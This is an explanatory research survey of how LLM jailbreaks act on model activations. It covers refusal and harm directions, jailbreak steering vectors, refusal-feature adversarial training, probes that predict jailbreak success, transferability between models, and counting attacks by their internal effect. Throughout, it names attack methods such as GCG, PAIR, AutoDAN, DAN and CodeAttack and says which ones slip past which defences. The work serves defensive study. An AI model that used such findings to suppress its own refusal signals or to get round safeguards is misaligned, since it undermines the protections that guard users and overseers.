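A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are its activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and differences in meaning often correspond to directions in that space. To find a direction for harm, they average the activations $h(x)$ over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

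$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, h(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, h(x).$$

In the detective novel example, the first set would contain requests for the murderer's name and the second would contain questions about the setting. The further a new prompt's activations lie along $r$, the more strongly the model represents it as harmful.

Researchers can change a model's activations while it is running. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in these activations largely controls refusal in many open models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

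A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations, while a non-linear one can combine them in more complicated ways.

### Vectors from one jailbreak that stop another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests for *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each type that worked well, they compared the model's activations at the end of a request with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 requests. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type shifts the activations.

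Vectors from different jailbreak types pointed in fairly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Two other vectors were much less similar to them: an unrelated one for happiness, and one for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak.

The researchers then took successful jailbreaks and, while the model answered, subtracted a vector that usually came from another type of jailbreak. The table shows how many jailbreaks still succeeded.

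| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |

Even the vector from GCG, which adds gibberish to a request, stopped every jailbreak tested on the first three models. The middle column suggests that the harm direction accounts for much but not all of the effect on every model except MPT. Effective jailbreaks also lowered the representation of harm in most of the models, but the size of the drop did not predict success. For example, rewriting requests as poems caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B.

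The subtraction test may make jailbreaks look more alike than they are. Each vector comes from comparing prompts the model tends to answer with prompts it tends to refuse, so the vectors may be similar partly because they all reflect that difference in outcome. Subtracting one also pushes the model towards refusal, which could stop even a jailbreak that works differently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives some support to this second concern. Adding the harm direction to a small Qwen model under attack restored refusals for 71% to 83% of harmful requests at the best settings, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

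In Ball and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points for Vicuna and MPT, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen.

### Training without the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind GPTFuzzer, ran a cleaner test in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They studied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates on three models. All four attacks shifted the activations opposite to the direction $r$ defined above, which they call the "refusal feature".

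They then restored the feature to $c$, its average level on the same requests without a jailbreak. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r.$$

Restoring the feature disabled almost all the attacks without making the answers worse. If an attack had left the feature alone, this step would have changed little, because the feature's level would already have been near $c$.

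This result suggested a way to train a model without jailbreak prompts. The program shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals but sometimes removes the refusal feature from the model's activations, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Because training changes the model, the program recalculates the feature every four steps.

The next table gives attack success rates. The second row for each model used the same training requests without removing the feature.

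| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added training | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, feature removed | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no added training | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Mistral 7B, refusals only | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
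| Mistral 7B, feature removed | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 7B, no added training | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 7B, refusals only | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 7B, feature removed | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

Ordinary refusal training barely improved Llama's resistance to attacks, while removing the feature more than halved the success rates of GCG and PAIR. The training used no prompts from any of the four attacks, so this is fairly strong evidence that a defence can work against attacks that were not used to train it.

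Some GCG prompts still succeeded by leading the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu, Do and colleagues had calculated the feature from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using a more varied set. Their method therefore still needs variety in the instructions that define the feature, though not in the attacks.

Other teams have had mixed results with this approach. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that they could not reliably reproduce the original results. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, built a similar defence that removes one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It reduced the success rate of CodeAttack, which was not in the training data, from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral 7B.

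Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training. GCG succeeded against the resulting Llama model 14.0% of the time, about the same as the 13.3% for the original team's model. But when they tested it with the refusal direction removed, it answered 75.8% of harmful requests, compared with 10.4% in the original paper. The two teams used different judges and trained their models differently, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

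### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured two directions. The harm signal, taken at the end of the request, reflects whether the model represents the request as harmful. The refusal signal, taken just before the answer starts, reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Plain harmful requests raised both signals in Llama 3.1 8B, but successful jailbreaks had three different patterns:

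| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

The PAIR result is odd because the model answered even though the refusal signal was high. It also seems to contradict the finding that PAIR lowers the refusal feature. The conflict may partly come from how the features are named. Yu, Do and colleagues measured their feature at the last token of the user's turn, so it may be closer to what Chua and colleagues call harm.

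Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both signals together while reading and answering harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR and from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasive rewording (PAP), but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for CodeAttack. The method strengthens signals that are already present, and requests disguised as code produced almost none.

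Different attacks may also work the same way only because current safety training leaves one weak point. Coalson and Hong found that six quite different attacks all weakened the same refusal direction, by up to 83%. They trained models to refuse with that direction removed, found the direction the models used next, and removed both in the next round. After up to ten rounds, the six attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average across five models. But one attack, which reorders the words of a request, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

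The attacks also looked less alike inside a model trained this way. In Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two new directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. GCG weakened all five by only 10% to 15%.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the weak point to repetitive training data. In a model with one billion parameters, training on refusals with similar openings concentrated the refusal behaviour in a few directions. More varied openings made the behaviour harder to remove. Developers may therefore need to vary the refusals they train on as well as the attacks.

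### Probes tested on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence against a shared mechanism in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, which is partly a response to the first version of Ball and colleagues' *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether each attempt would succeed.

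When the training data included every attack type, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. If all jailbreaks relied on the same simple feature, the probes should have detected it in the left-out attack. The table gives the probes' average accuracy.

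| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

These averages seem to include one ordinary test alongside the ten that each left out an attack, so the true figures are probably slightly lower. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different, non-linear features of prompts.

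The low accuracy has other possible explanations, though. On Ministral, one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median attack succeeded 26% of the time. A probe could do well on familiar attacks by learning which ones usually work, but this wouldn't help with a new one.

The probes' threshold for predicting success could also be wrong. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but each held-out attack seems to have been tested on all 300 requests. On Gemma, even the best attack succeeded only about 35% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least about 65% of the time. All three trained probes did worse. They may have ranked the prompts fairly well but predicted success too often, which accuracy alone cannot show.

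The non-linear probes were not consistently better than the linear ones on attacks left out of their training either. The stronger evidence for non-linear features comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers used the probes to steer the models towards refusal. On 100 plain harmful requests, the average share that the models answered fell from 21.0% to 15.2% with the linear probe and to 4.8% with the non-linear probe, a small neural network. This is causal evidence that the network found something relevant to refusal. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show whether the same steering would stop an unfamiliar attack.

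Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Researchers have also studied why some jailbreaks carry over from one model to another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 strategies on 313 harmful requests with 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by giving both 10,000 harmless prompts and finding each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

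$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

When two models were very similar, jailbreaks that worked strongly on one usually worked on the other. For less similar models, the results varied. To test whether similarity helped jailbreaks carry over, the researchers trained one model on another's harmless answers. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks carried over between them more often.

Jailbreaks can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, which the similarity between the two models can't explain because it is the same in both directions. For example, Rainbow Teaming's prompts transferred far better from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B than from Mistral 7B to Llama 2. The strength of the jailbreaks could explain this, because a prompt that defeats a well-defended model is probably strong.

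These results imply that a developer should test a new model against jailbreaks that worked on similar ones. But they do not establish that different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model, because two nearly identical models would share all their weaknesses even if each jailbreak exploited a different one. Angell and colleagues recommend adding safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, because they think the problem lies deeper than safety training.

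### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Ball and colleagues tested whether changing the activations could stop a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict which jailbreaks would succeed. All jailbreaks might have to weaken the same signal, but if they do so by different amounts and with different side effects, a probe trained on some of them could misjudge the rest. The weak relationship between harm reduction and jailbreak success fits this explanation.

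Llama 3.2 3B is the only model in both studies, and its results don't strongly support either side. Subtracting jailbreak vectors left between 9% and 18% of jailbreaks working, a weaker result than on most of the other models. The linear probe was 64% accurate on attacks left out of its training data, the second-best result for that kind of probe.

The evidence for a shared route is strongest for disguises in ordinary language and for GCG. It is weaker for encoded requests, because Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings and *HARC* performed worst against CodeAttack, which also hides the request in an unusual format. Ball and colleagues also left out all attacks over several turns. Most of the studies' experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results could differ in current commercial models.

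Even if different jailbreaks share a signal inside a model, that signal may not protect the model from someone who tries to suppress it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a linear probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found probes about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers, but it tested them on fixed sets of jailbreaks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that adversarial attacks remained difficult for every method it tested.

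Even if different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model, training on a narrow set of them would not be enough by itself to make the model safe. In the WildTeaming experiments, training on forum templates gave almost no protection against other tactics. If both kinds of attack work the same way, that training must have taught the model to recognise the templates without fixing the weakness they exploit. Training that targets the weakness directly has produced more promising results.

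### Counting attacks by their internal effect

If different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model, counting wordings or strategies overstates how many different weaknesses a set of prompts tests. Researchers could instead count distinct internal effects by calculating the Vendi score from the similarity between jailbreak vectors. Suppose 13 types of jailbreak are all equally similar to one another. At a cosine similarity of 0.49, the lowest average that Ball and colleagues found, they would count as about 6.4 completely different types. At 0.66, the highest, they would count as about 4.1.

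Counting attacks by their internal effects can also favour ones that look repetitive. *OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for comparing attacks, gives PAIR a text diversity score of 0.787 and CodeAttack only 0.108. CodeAttack therefore adds little variety of wording to a test set, and counts as only one strategy. But it affects the harm and refusal signals differently from DAN and PAIR, and the *HARC* defence did not cover it well. A developer using that defence would learn more from a few CodeAttack prompts than from another hundred written by PAIR.

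This kind of count requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. It would also apply only to the model measured. A separate classifier that screens prompts has its own activations, and two attacks with the same effect on the target could affect the classifier differently. Developers who rely on such a classifier would still need to test it with prompts that vary in wording and strategy.
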